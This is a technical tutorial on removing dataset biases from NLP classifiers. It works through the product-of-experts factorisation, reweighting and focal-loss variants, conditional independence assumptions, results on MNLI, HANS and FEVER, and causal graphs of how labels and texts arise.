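An invented training set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Pizza is mentioned in 800 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones, so p(positive|pizza) is 0.8. Lukewarm wording, such as "It was fine, I suppose", occurs in 300 positive and 200 negative reviews, so p(positive|lukewarm) is 0.6. If the two features are independent within each label, 80% of the 300 lukewarm positive reviews mention pizza (240), as do 20% of the 200 lukewarm negative ones (40). The probability that a lukewarm review mentioning pizza is positive is then 240/280, or about 0.857.

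The factorisation gives the same figure without the counts. The priors are equal, so p(y) cancels. The product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for positive and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for negative, so the probability of positive is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 0.857. Dividing each class's probability by the biased part's contribution reverses the calculation. The results are 0.857/0.8 = 1.071 for positive and 0.143/0.2 = 0.714 for negative, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4.

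If we then use the classifier in a city where pizza is equally common in good and bad reviews, 60% of lukewarm pizza reviews will be positive, so the divided figure of 0.6 is correct and the original 0.857 is too high.

### When p(y) can be left out

Many debiasing methods multiply the two models' outputs and ignore p(y). Clark and colleagues give three reasons for ignoring it, each for a different dataset. In MNLI, the labels are about equally common, so dividing by p(y) changes almost nothing. In their question-answering data, the bias-only model picks out a position in a passage and cannot easily learn a class prior. In visual question answering, they want to remove the prior anyway.

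Leaving out p(y) removes the prior from what the main model learns. Xiong and colleagues show that the ideal main model is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y|x^b). Under the factorisation, this ratio is proportional to p(y|x^g)/p(y), which is proportional to p(x^g|y) by Bayes' rule. The main model therefore behaves as if all labels were equally common. Xiong and colleagues equate the ideal main model with p(y|x^g), which is exact only when the labels are equally common.

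The difference can be large. Suppose 20% of a firm's emails are complaints and the task-relevant features of one email give a probability of 0.5 that it is a complaint. Dividing by the prior gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a complaint and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for anything else, so after normalising, the main model's output for a complaint is 0.8. That is too high if complaints still make up 20% of the inbox, but correct if the firm tests the filter on equal numbers of complaints and other emails. FEVER resembles the second case, because its development set is balanced and its training set is not. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) uses the product without p(y) on FEVER, where the omission may even help.

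Han and colleagues include p(y) in a constant that depends on the dataset. It doesn't vary with the text but does vary with the label, and they acknowledge in their appendix that it affects the optimisation.

### The exact identity

One can also carry out the derivation without assuming anything about independence. Line 3 becomes exact if it includes a correction factor:

r(y) = p(x^b|y, x^g) / p(x^b|y)

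p(y|x) ∝ p(y|x^g) · p(y|x^b) · r(y) / p(y)

The factor is the ratio of how common a text's x^b is among texts with the same label y and the same x^g to how common it is among all texts with label y. This ratio varies from text to text, except under conditional independence, where it is always 1.

The average of its logarithm over the data is a standard quantity. Since p(x^b|y, x^g) = p(x^b, x^g|y)/p(x^g|y),

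E[log r(y)] = E[log p(x^b, x^g|y) / (p(x^b|y) · p(x^g|y))] = I(x^b; x^g|y)

This is the conditional mutual information between x^b and x^g given y. It measures how much x^b reveals about x^g to someone who already knows the label. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two parts are conditionally independent.

Conditional independence is sufficient for the factorisation but not necessary, so the factorisation can give correct probabilities even when the conditional mutual information is large. Only the ratio of r(y) between labels affects the result, because rescaling cancels any factor the labels share. Suppose half the reviews are in French and half in English, language is unrelated to the rating, and both x^b and x^g reveal the language. This shared information contributes one bit of conditional mutual information, but r(y) is 2 for both labels, so it cancels.

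In corpus B, by contrast, all the information about the label is in the correction factor r(y). For a pair with both features, the product gives each label a probability of 0.5. Multiplying by r(y), which is 0 for contradiction and 2 for entailment, changes these probabilities to 0 and 1.

### When the biased feature repeats the evidence

Suppose a review site adds a thumbs-up symbol to every review that contains the word "delicious". Other sites don't, so the symbol is a biased feature, while "delicious" is task-relevant. The word occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones (these numbers are also invented), and the two labels are equally common. The probability that a review is positive is 0.8 given the word, 0.8 given the symbol, and still 0.8 given both, because the symbol adds no information about the label once the word is known.

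Dividing out the bias now gives 0.8/0.8 = 1 for positive and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for negative, which rescales to 0.5 for each. The main model therefore learns to treat "delicious" as no evidence. It doesn't use the word even on a site without the symbol, where the word is just as predictive as before.

The correction factor accounts for the loss exactly. Every review with "delicious" has the symbol, so r(y) is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for positive and 1/0.1 = 10 for negative. The product formula multiplies odds of 4:1 by 4:1 to get 16:1, and the factor 2.5/10 brings this back to 4:1. Dividing without the factor leaves p(y|x^g) · r(y), which here gives odds of 4:1 times 1:4, or even odds.

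The table compares this case with three others, all with equal priors. The probabilities are for the positive label, except in corpus B, where they are for contradiction. In that corpus, the negation word is x^b and the antonym is x^g.

| Relation between the parts, given the label | From x^g | From x^b | True value | Product of the two | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.60 |
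| x^b partly repeats x^g | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.667 |
| x^b fully repeats x^g | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.50 |
| Corpus B, both features present | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last row violates the assumption completely but is harmless. The negation word does not predict the label by itself, so dividing by its contribution changes nothing, and the main model still gives the right answer. The damage in the middle rows comes from evidence that both parts contain.

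Naive Bayes would count the evidence shared by "delicious" and the symbol twice and become overconfident, whereas a debiased classifier subtracts that evidence and becomes underconfident. Rennie, Shih and colleagues propose simple corrections in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*.

The training loss does not reveal this. A main model that outputs 0.5, multiplied by a bias-only model that outputs 0.8 and renormalised, gives the correct 0.8 on the training data. A main model proportional to p(y|x)/p(y|x^b) always makes the product fit, whether or not the assumption holds. The error appears only when the main model is used alone. Clark and colleagues call the assumption "often too strong", and they built a synthetic dataset, Dependent, in which other features of the text indicate when the bias is reliable.

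### Three separate premises

People usually use the factorisation in line 5 to get a classifier that works on the task distribution. This requires three premises: that a text splits into x^b and x^g, that the two parts are independent given the label, and that p(y|x^g) is the same in training and in the task. Papers often introduce all three together. For instance, He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, state them in one short passage, the third as the assumption that one component's relation to the label does not normally change. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* keeps the premises apart by defining "stable" and "complementary" features separately and treating how to extract them as a further question.

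Line 1 requires that the split into x^b and x^g keep everything in the text that bears on the label. Letting x^g be the whole text satisfies this trivially, but then x^b is part of x^g, and conditional independence fails as badly as it can. Making x^g smaller helps with independence but risks losing something the task needs. Han and colleagues describe separating the biased part from the rest as an ill-posed problem, even when the bias is known.

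In practice, researchers choose an input for the bias-only model and hope that it matches x^b. He et al. give their bias-only models deliberately insufficient inputs, such as the hypothesis alone or an unordered bag of words. They note that such an input may miss some biases and may also contain useful information, since a bag of words still narrows down what a sentence can mean. Karimi Mahabadi et al. make the same point about hypothesis-only models.

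The split is most plausible for surface patterns that can be removed without changing the meaning. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes such patterns as yes-or-no rules over the text. Statistical tests discard those with no reliable link to a label, and small edits then delete each remaining pattern while keeping the label the same. The edited text is close to x^g. The thumbs-up symbol could be removed without changing the meaning, but the "not" in an NLI hypothesis often could not.

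**Independence.** Even a perfect split does not make the parts independent, as the thumbs-up symbol shows. Independence can also depend on how the split is drawn, which *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* unintentionally illustrates. Its method keeps x^b but relearns how it relates to the label in each new setting, using the predictions from x^g as noisy labels. It then combines the predictions from both parts with the log-odds formula. The noisy labels are usable because conditional independence makes their errors unrelated to x^b within each class. On synthetic data that satisfy the assumption, relearning raised test accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%, near the best possible 90%.

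On a second synthetic dataset, x^g directly influences x^b, so the assumption fails. The method still went from 74.9% to 88.6%. The paper suggests that the violation may be weak in the test setting, or that a weaker condition may be enough. The equations that generate the data allow another explanation. They define x^b as the exclusive-or of the noisy label and x^g, so it is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. A network that takes the exclusive-or of x^b and x^g cancels the influence of x^g and recovers the noisy label. The noise is independent of everything else, so this recovered feature is independent of x^g given the label. The method learns its own features and penalises conditional dependence, so it may well have learned to separate the noisy label from x^g in this way.

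**Stability** is the premise that p(y|x^g) is the same in the task distribution as in the training data. The first two premises only ensure that division recovers the training-data value. If the classifier is then used in a country where people write "It was fine, I suppose" mostly after bad meals, the division still returns 0.6, which is wrong for that country.

This premise also has two versions. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* assumes that p(y|x^g) stays the same across settings. He and colleagues instead hold fixed p(x^g|y), how often people with a given opinion write in a given way. The two assumptions agree if the label proportions do not change, and otherwise conflict. In the earlier example, lukewarm wording occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, so a review with such wording has a 0.6 probability of being positive when the labels are equally common. If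 80% of reviews in a new setting are positive and people write as before, the odds become 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.2, a probability of 0.857. A main model trained without p(y) has learned the part that He and colleagues hold fixed, so multiplying in the new label proportions corrects it.

### Why the independence must be given the label

Requiring plain independence from x^b penalises even a perfect classifier, as Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*. Plain independence was for a time the usual goal in adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier so that a second network cannot predict the biased feature from the classifier's internal representation. It sounds more natural than conditional independence because it seems that a debiased classifier should have nothing to do with x^b.

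In the pizza example, if 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of the others are positive, a classifier that judges every review correctly will call 80% of pizza reviews positive and 20% of the others. Its output is correlated with pizza even if it ignores the word. To remove the correlation, it would have to get some reviews wrong. Among the positive reviews, its output is always "positive", with or without pizza, so it passes the conditional version of the test.

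Reimers and colleagues prove this for a linear model. A signal S determines the label, L = ζS. In the biased training data the signal also influences the bias variable, B = αS + βB*, where B* is independent of S. The ideal classifier recovers S and outputs ζS. Its covariance with B is

cov(ζS, B) = ζα · var(S)

This covariance is zero only if the signal never varies, the data are unbiased (α = 0) or the label does not depend on the signal (ζ = 0). Training the classifier to reduce it therefore weakens the link between the output and the signal that makes the classifier accurate. The covariance that remains after subtracting what L explains is exactly zero.

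Their experiments use images, not text. In one, the training set has 600 tiny pictures in which every cross is green and every square is violet, and the test set mixes shapes and colours freely. With shape as the label, a network without debiasing averaged 81.9% over 100 runs. Four existing methods based on plain independence scored between 73.6% and 77.1%, and three versions of the conditional method scored between 84.0% and 85.4%. With a penalty on mutual information, changing only the criterion from plain to conditional independence raised the score from 58.3% to 84.0%. These figures probably overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because the team chose the settings on an unbiased validation set, which an analyst with only biased data would not have.

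The team also trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs in which fur colour predicted the species to varying degrees. The conditional version of one penalty beat the plain version at all ten levels of bias, by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. Part of that advantage arises because the plain penalty can do worse than no debiasing. When 10% of the dogs and 90% of the cats had dark fur, the plain penalty scored 75.9%, the conditional one 80.1% and no debiasing 80.0%.

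The theorem supports conditional independence as a test of a classifier's output, but the factorisation also requires x^g and x^b to be independent given the label. In the proof, L is a fixed multiple of S, so the label completely determines the signal. Text labels are coarser, since "positive" covers both "fine" and "superb". If pizza makes people especially enthusiastic, positive reviews that mention it will contain "superb" more often than other positive reviews. A perfect classifier's yes-or-no output would still pass the conditional test, but x^g and x^b would be dependent given the label, so line 3 would fail.

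## Training a classifier with the factorisation

Product-of-experts training builds the division by p(y|x^b) into the classifier's training. Clark and colleagues first train a bias-only model with ordinary cross-entropy, giving it only the features that the final classifier should not rely on. They then freeze this model and train the main model, which takes the whole text as input. The loss for each training example is the cross-entropy of the normalised product of the two models' predicted probabilities. After training, they use only the main model.

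The bias-only model can be simple. For HANS, Clark et al. used a linear classifier with five measures of word overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. He et al. compared three bias-only models on MNLI: a BERT model given only the hypothesis (52.5% accuracy), a bag-of-words model (66.1%) and a classifier with hand-built overlap and negation features (65.4%). Karimi Mahabadi et al. train the bias-only and main models at the same time, which saves a step. They stop the bias-only model's loss from changing any component that the two models share, because the main model could otherwise learn the bias through that component.

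Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, train a bias-only model without specifying the bias. The model is a BERT with 4 million parameters, against 110 million for the main model, and it reads the whole text. They looked at the 1,000 MNLI training examples that it got wrong with the most confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, mostly with high word overlap. The small model had evidently learned the two standard biases without being given them.

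This replaces knowledge of the bias with an assumption that small models learn little besides the bias. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that some outside knowledge of this kind is necessary. For any learning algorithm, there is a task that some classifier solves with 90% accuracy in every setting, but on which the algorithm, given labelled data from one setting, does no better than chance in another.

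### The gradient on the main model

The main model computes a score m_k, called a logit, for each label k, and its probability for that label is proportional to e^(m_k). Let b_k be the bias-only model's probability for label k. The combined probability is

p̂_k = b_k e^(m_k) / Σ_j b_j e^(m_j)

If the correct label is y, the loss is

L = −log p̂_y = −m_y − log b_y + log Σ_j b_j e^(m_j)

The b's are constants, since the bias-only model is frozen. Differentiating with respect to m_k, the first term gives −1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The last term gives b_k e^(m_k) / Σ_j b_j e^(m_j), which is p̂_k. So

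∂L/∂m_k = p̂_k − 1[k = y]

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same gradient with the main model's own probability in place of p̂_k.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model assigns each a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct label's logit is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the bias-only model assigns the correct label 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9 and the gradient shrinks to −0.1, so the main model learns little from an example that the bias-only model already predicts well. If the bias-only model assigns the correct label only 0.1, the gradient grows to −0.9.

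An example can still produce a large gradient for the main model after the main model classifies it correctly. If the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the bias-only model gives it 0.01, the combined probability is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.5, compared with −0.01 in ordinary training. The gradient is zero when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and is the same as in ordinary training when the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

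Small gradients would not by themselves keep the main model from learning the bias, because many small pushes in the same direction add up. The main model ignores the bias because the pushes cancel. In the invented restaurant reviews, 80% of those that mention pizza are positive. If the main model is undecided about them, the average gradient on the positive logit in ordinary training is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3

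so the model learns to associate pizza with praise. With a bias-only model that gives 0.8, the gradient is −0.2 on each positive review and 0.8 on each negative one, and the average is

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

Among the lukewarm pizza reviews, 85.7% are positive. The average gradient on these reviews starts at −0.057 and reaches zero when the main model's own probability is 0.6, the value the factorisation assigns to lukewarm wording.

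### Residual fitting, reweighting and focal loss

He and colleagues arrived at the same method under the name residual fitting. They add the two models' logits, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and train the main model on whatever error remains. They also rewrite the loss, up to a constant, as

−log p_y + log Σ_k b_k p_k

where p is the main model's own output. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second penalises the main model for putting its probability on the same labels as the bias-only model.

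Other methods leave the main model's output alone and multiply each example's loss by a weight w_y, which depends on how well the bias-only model predicted the correct label. For a given text the average loss is then −Σ_y p(y|x) w_y log p_y, which is lowest when p_y is proportional to p(y|x) w_y. This rule makes it easy to compare the methods:

- Inverse reweighting uses the weight 1/b_y. Its optimum is proportional to p(y|x)/b_y, which Xiong and colleagues show is also the optimum of the product and of residual fitting.
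- Clark and colleagues use the weight 1 − b_y as a baseline.
- Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, uses (1 − b_y)^γ, normally with γ = 2. Setting γ = 1 gives Clark and colleagues' baseline.

The table applies the rule to two cases. The first is the lukewarm pizza review, for which the debiased answer is 0.6. The second has three equally common labels and a biased feature that almost rules one out, giving bias-only probabilities of 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03. Nothing else in the text bears on the label, so the debiased answer for the nearly excluded label is one third.

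| Training method | Lukewarm pizza review: positive | Nearly excluded label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Product, residual fitting or weight 1/b_y | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Weight 1 − b_y | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

With two labels, 1 − b_y is the bias-only probability of the other label, so this weight has the same effect on the odds as dividing by b_y. With three labels, weighting and dividing have different effects, and most of the bias can remain after weighting. Focal loss with γ = 2 divides out a two-label bias twice, so the main model classifies a mildly positive review as negative. Another variant, learned-mixin, lets the main model adjust how much the bias-only model counts for each text, and its optimum also differs from the product's.

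Methods with the same optimum can still behave differently on finite data. Inverse weighting can produce very large weights. In SNLI, for example, each of the 13 exceptions for "nobody" would get a weight of about 364. In product training, by contrast, the gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

Puli and colleagues describe a version of inverse reweighting with the weight p(y)/p(y|x^b), which makes the label and the biased feature independent in the reweighted data. Because this weighting leaves the label distribution p(y) unchanged, its optimum under conditional independence is exactly p(y|x^g), even when some labels are more common than others.

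The product can also be justified without assuming conditional independence. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a classifier after adding to each label's logit the logarithm of how often that label and the example's biased feature occur together. This has the same effect as multiplying by p(y|x^b). They prove that the resulting classifier maximises accuracy averaged equally over all combinations of label and biased feature, provided the text determines the biased feature.

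The result assumes that the texts within each combination do not change. In the thumbs-up example, rebalancing the combinations would make both the symbol and the word "delicious" uninformative. The main model's output of 0.5 is correct for that rebalanced collection, but not for a site without the symbol.

### Results where independence holds by construction

Clark and colleagues tested the product on versions of MNLI with an artificial bias. In the Indicator dataset, they put "0", "1" or "2" at the start of each hypothesis, and the token matched the label 80% of the time. In Excluder, the token matched the label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one of the three labels. In both datasets, the token is independent of the rest of the text given the label. The bias-only model's only input was the token. The table gives accuracy on a test set with random tokens and on one where the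 tokens are as informative as in training.

| Training method | Indicator, random tokens | Indicator, informative tokens | Excluder, random tokens | Excluder, informative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 86.5 | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| Weight 1 − b_y | 75.4 | 82.7 | 70.4 | 83.3 |
| Product | 76.3 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 80.4 |
| Ordinary, on data with random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

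The last row is an upper bound, from a model trained without a useful token. With random tokens, the product recovers 72% of the accuracy lost to the bias on Indicator and 85% on Excluder. Reweighting does nearly as well on Indicator but recovers only about a fifth on Excluder. Clark and colleagues attribute the low recovery on Excluder to nearly uniform weights, since the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example.

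Even here the product does not remove the bias completely. A classifier that ignored the token would score the same on both test sets, but the product-trained model scores 5 points higher on Indicator when the token is informative. The other likely reason for the remaining gap is that the main model effectively learns from fewer examples. Clark and colleagues point out that it has little need to solve those on which the bias-only model does well.

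He et al. ran a similar test on SNLI, varying how often a word added to the hypothesis indicated the correct label. Their bias-only model saw the whole hypothesis, as if the analyst knew only roughly where the bias was. When the word was correct for 90% of training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while models trained by residual fitting lost at most about 5. If the word is always correct, the method stops working because the bias-only model is perfect and the main model's gradient is zero on every example.

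They also tried deleting every training example that the bias-only model got right. With the hypothesis-only model, this reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 65.5%, while residual fitting kept it at 84.3%. Deletion wastes data and reverses the clue. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other labels. When the deletions were based on the bag-of-words model, BERT answered "non-entailment" for most HANS examples.

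### HANS and the cost on MNLI

On real biases the gains are smaller and less regular. With BERT, Clark and colleagues raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% with the product and to 69.2% with the simple weight 1 − b_y. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0% and 83.5% respectively. They noticed high variance between runs, so the difference between the two methods may be due to chance. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged four runs and found a similar ordering on HANS, with 61.9% for ordinary training, 66.3% for the product and 69.3% for focal loss. Raising γ to 3 increased the focal loss result to 72.0%, but they chose that value using HANS itself, and MNLI accuracy fell to 82.8%.

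The averages don't show that accuracy on entailments fell. Sanh and colleagues report results for the two halves of HANS separately, over six runs. With ordinary training, BERT got 98% of the entailments and 27% of the non-entailments right. With the product and their small bias-only model, it got 81% and 56%. Some of the gain on non-entailments therefore comes from a weaker tendency to answer "entailment", not only from a better ability to tell the two apart.

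Some loss of accuracy on MNLI is expected, because the bias is useful evidence there. Suppose a pizza review has slightly negative wording, for which p(positive|x^g) is 0.4. In the training distribution, the mention of pizza raises the probability of "positive" to 0.73, so "positive" is usually the right answer, but the debiased model answers "negative". Sanh and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding ordinary cross-entropy to the product loss. MNLI accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.3%, but accuracy on non-entailments fell from 56% to 41%.

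The trade-off is not always this large. On FEVER, with a claim-only bias model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the product to raise accuracy on the Symmetric set from 56.5% to 66.3% without lowering it on the ordinary development set. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used confidence regularisation to gain 7 points on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. This method trains the main model to match an ordinary classifier's probabilities, after flattening them on examples that are easy for the bias-only model. *DBR* (2025), which masks suspected shortcut words, reports better results on HANS than earlier debiasing methods, with MNLI accuracy similar to ordinary BERT's.

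A larger model can help more than any of these methods. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), BERT-large reached 74.1% accuracy on HANS and RoBERTa-large reached 77.1%, both without debiasing. Both were also more accurate on MNLI than the smaller BERT.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports almost no loss of accuracy on SNLI. The accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model, went from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The method weights each example by 1/c^1.5, where c is the highest probability the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, rather than multiplying the two models' outputs as the title suggests. This weight is the same for every label of a given text, so by the rule above it does not change the optimum of ordinary training.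 Any debiasing has to come from how the weights change which examples a limited model fits best.

The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the lower figure is possible if the accuracy and agreement figures come from the same test set, since models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must agree on at least 46.8% of the pairs. At that lower accuracy, a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of the pairs, only about 4 points less than the ordinary model did. On 150 test pairs with both negation and high overlap, the weighted model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs.

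### What the main model learns instead

The product removes only what the bias-only model has learned. Any other pattern that predicts the label in training counts as part of x^g, even another shortcut. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this with six artificial two-label tasks. Each dataset contained the real task and two shortcuts, a targeted one that the bias-only probabilities reflected and a hidden one that they did not. In the synonym task, for example, the model had to decide whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness". In the targeted shortcut, changing "hate" to "like" signalled entailment and changing it to "love" signalled non-entailment. The hidden shortcut was whether the two sentences began with the same phrase.

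The next table shows how often BERT's predictions followed each shortcut before and after product training. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence. The last column gives accuracy on test examples without either shortcut.

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
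| Check sums for divisibility by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0% → 93.8% |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Product training eliminated the targeted shortcut in all six tasks, so a test that measured only that shortcut would have counted every task as a success. However, the model came to rely more on the hidden shortcut in each one. Part of this increase may be mechanical, since a model that no longer follows the targeted shortcut can follow the hidden one where the two disagree. But accuracy without shortcuts improved noticeably only on the synonym task. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, the model switched almost entirely to the hidden shortcut and stayed at chance on the task itself.

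Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut from the data, leaving only the task to learn. Product training raised accuracy on comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.2%, but lowered it on comparing sums from 85.3% to 69.8%. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed near 50%. Removing a shortcut helps a model that can learn the task from the remaining examples, and BERT could not learn these two tasks.

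MNLI has at least two known shortcuts, and the same problem can occur there. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. trained BERT against a hypothesis-only model, accuracy on the pairs that such a model gets wrong rose from 77.6% to 79.2%, but accuracy on HANS fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. He et al. saw gains on HANS with a hypothesis-only model, so the result varies between implementations. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. multiplied in both a hypothesis-only model and a word-overlap model, they got 78.6% on the hard pairs and 68.0% on HANS. This joint product needs a stronger assumption than the original, because the two sets of biased features must also be independent of each other given the label. If the two sets share evidence, the product counts it twice, as naive Bayes does.

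## When the direction of causation breaks the assumption

In the Indicator dataset, Clark and colleagues made the biased token independent of the rest of the text by choosing it at random once they knew the label. In ordinary data, whether x^g and x^b are independent given the label depends on how the texts and labels came about. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a research centre that trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis in medical records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in writing style, such as the boilerplate at the start of each record. The boilerplate therefore predicts the diagnosis in the pooled data but is useless within any one hospital. Here the doctor reaches a diagnosis and then writes it up, so the label comes before the text. In content moderation the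 order is reversed, because moderators read a post before they label it.

### The two causal graphs

Veitch and colleagues draw a causal graph for each order. Both graphs contain the label Y, the text, and an attribute Z that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre. The text has up to three parts. Z does not influence the first part, which corresponds to x^g. The second part, x^b, carries traces of Z but has no causal link with Y. The third part has causal links with both. Leaving out the third part, the graphs are:

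Label shapes text: x^g ← Y - - - Z → x^b

Text produces label: x^g → Y - - - Z → x^b

An arrow runs from cause to effect. The dashed line is an association between Y and Z, neither of which causes the other. This association makes x^b predictive, and it can come from confounding or selection. Under confounding, a third factor influences both Y and Z. For example, fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings to all films than horror fans do. Under selection, Y and Z both affect whether an example enters the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will predict high ratings in that dataset.

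### When the label shapes the text

A star rating belongs to the first graph, if we take the rating to express an opinion that the reviewer already had when writing. Once the rating is fixed, x^g depends on nothing else in the graph, and x^b depends only on Z. Summing over the values of Z gives

p(x^g, x^b|y) = Σ_z p(z|y) · p(x^g|y) · p(x^b|z) = p(x^g|y) · p(x^b|y)

This is conditional independence given the label. It holds for confounding and for selection, and however strongly Y and Z are associated.

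The derivation fails if part of the text depends on both Y and Z. "Terrifying" is praise in a review of a horror film and a complaint in a review of a children's film, so among five-star reviews the word is much more common in those of horror films. If the analyst counts "terrifying" as part of x^g, then x^g and x^b are dependent given the label. Counting it as part of x^b can restore the independence, but division then removes all the information the word provides about the rating.

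MNLI also belongs to the first graph, because its workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. Negation and the rest of the hypothesis can still be dependent given the label, because the choice of an antonym can depend on both the label and the negation, as in corpus B. The thumbs-up symbol violates the assumption in a different way, because the site adds it in response to the word "delicious" and the graph has no arrow from x^g to Z.

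### When the text produces the label

Helpfulness votes belong to the second graph, since readers vote after reading the review. Suppose that books attract enthusiastic reviewers and readers who vote generously. Enthusiasm then predicts votes because both depend on the type of product. Veitch and colleagues use this as an example of confounding. The label has two causes, the quality of the review and the generosity of its readers, and conditioning on the label makes them statistically dependent.

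Two fair coins show how. Let G be 1 if a review is informative and U be 1 if its readers are generous. The coins are independent. A review gets the label "helpful" if G or U is 1, and its biased feature x^b, enthusiastic wording, is an exact copy of U. The four combinations of G and U are equally common, and three of them produce a helpful review:

| G | U | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unhelpful |
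| 0 | 1 | helpful |
| 1 | 0 | helpful |
| 1 | 1 | helpful |

Among helpful reviews, G is always 1 when U = 0, because nothing else could have earned the votes, but it is 1 only half the time when U = 1. So x^b provides information about x^g only once the label is known. Statisticians call this explaining away, because generous readers account for the votes and make an informative review less likely.

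The factorisation now gives a wrong answer. Three quarters of all reviews are helpful, as are half of those with G = 0 and half of those with U = 0. For a review with both coins at 0, the product is 0.5 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.33 for helpful and 0.5 × 0.5/0.25 = 1 for unhelpful. Rescaling these two values to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.25 that the review is helpful, but the true probability is 0.

In product-of-experts training, the bias-only model predicts "helpful" with certainty whenever U = 1, so the main model gets no gradient from those reviews. It learns only from reviews with U = 0, where the label always equals G, and so learns that uninformative reviews are never helpful, although half of them are in the training data. This makes the main model badly overconfident if the task is to predict votes. But if the task is to find informative reviews, and votes were only a proxy for that,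 it has learned the right rule despite the failed assumption.

### Why selection is different

Selection preserves conditional independence even when the text produces the label. Suppose a shop has 400 enthusiastic and 400 unenthusiastic reviews that readers found helpful, and 80% of each group give the product's measurements. The shop deletes three quarters of these unenthusiastic reviews at random. Enthusiasm now predicts helpfulness in the shop's remaining reviews, but about 80 of the 100 unenthusiastic reviews left still give measurements, the same proportion as in the enthusiastic group.

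In general, if the chance of inclusion depends only on y and z, it is the same for every x^g with that label and attribute. Writing S = 1 for inclusion,

p(x^g, z|y, S = 1) = p(x^g|y) · p(z|y, S = 1)

This assumes that Z had no influence on the label before selection. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if, once x^g and Z are known, the rest of the text gives no information about Y. This condition fails when enthusiasm leads a reviewer to write a longer and more detailed review, because the detail really makes the review more helpful. The label then has two causes within the text, x^g and the extra detail, and conditioning on the label links them, as in the example of the two coins.

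### The matching penalty

A classifier is counterfactually invariant if its output would not change if only Z changed. Such a classifier can use only the part of the text that Z does not influence. The graphs determine how that part relates to Z, and Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues follows from that relationship. The last column of the table gives the theorem for a classifier f.

| How the data arise | x^g and x^b independent given Y? | An invariant f(X) must be |
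|---|---|---|
| Label shapes text | Yes, if no part of the text depends on both Y and Z | independent of Z given Y |
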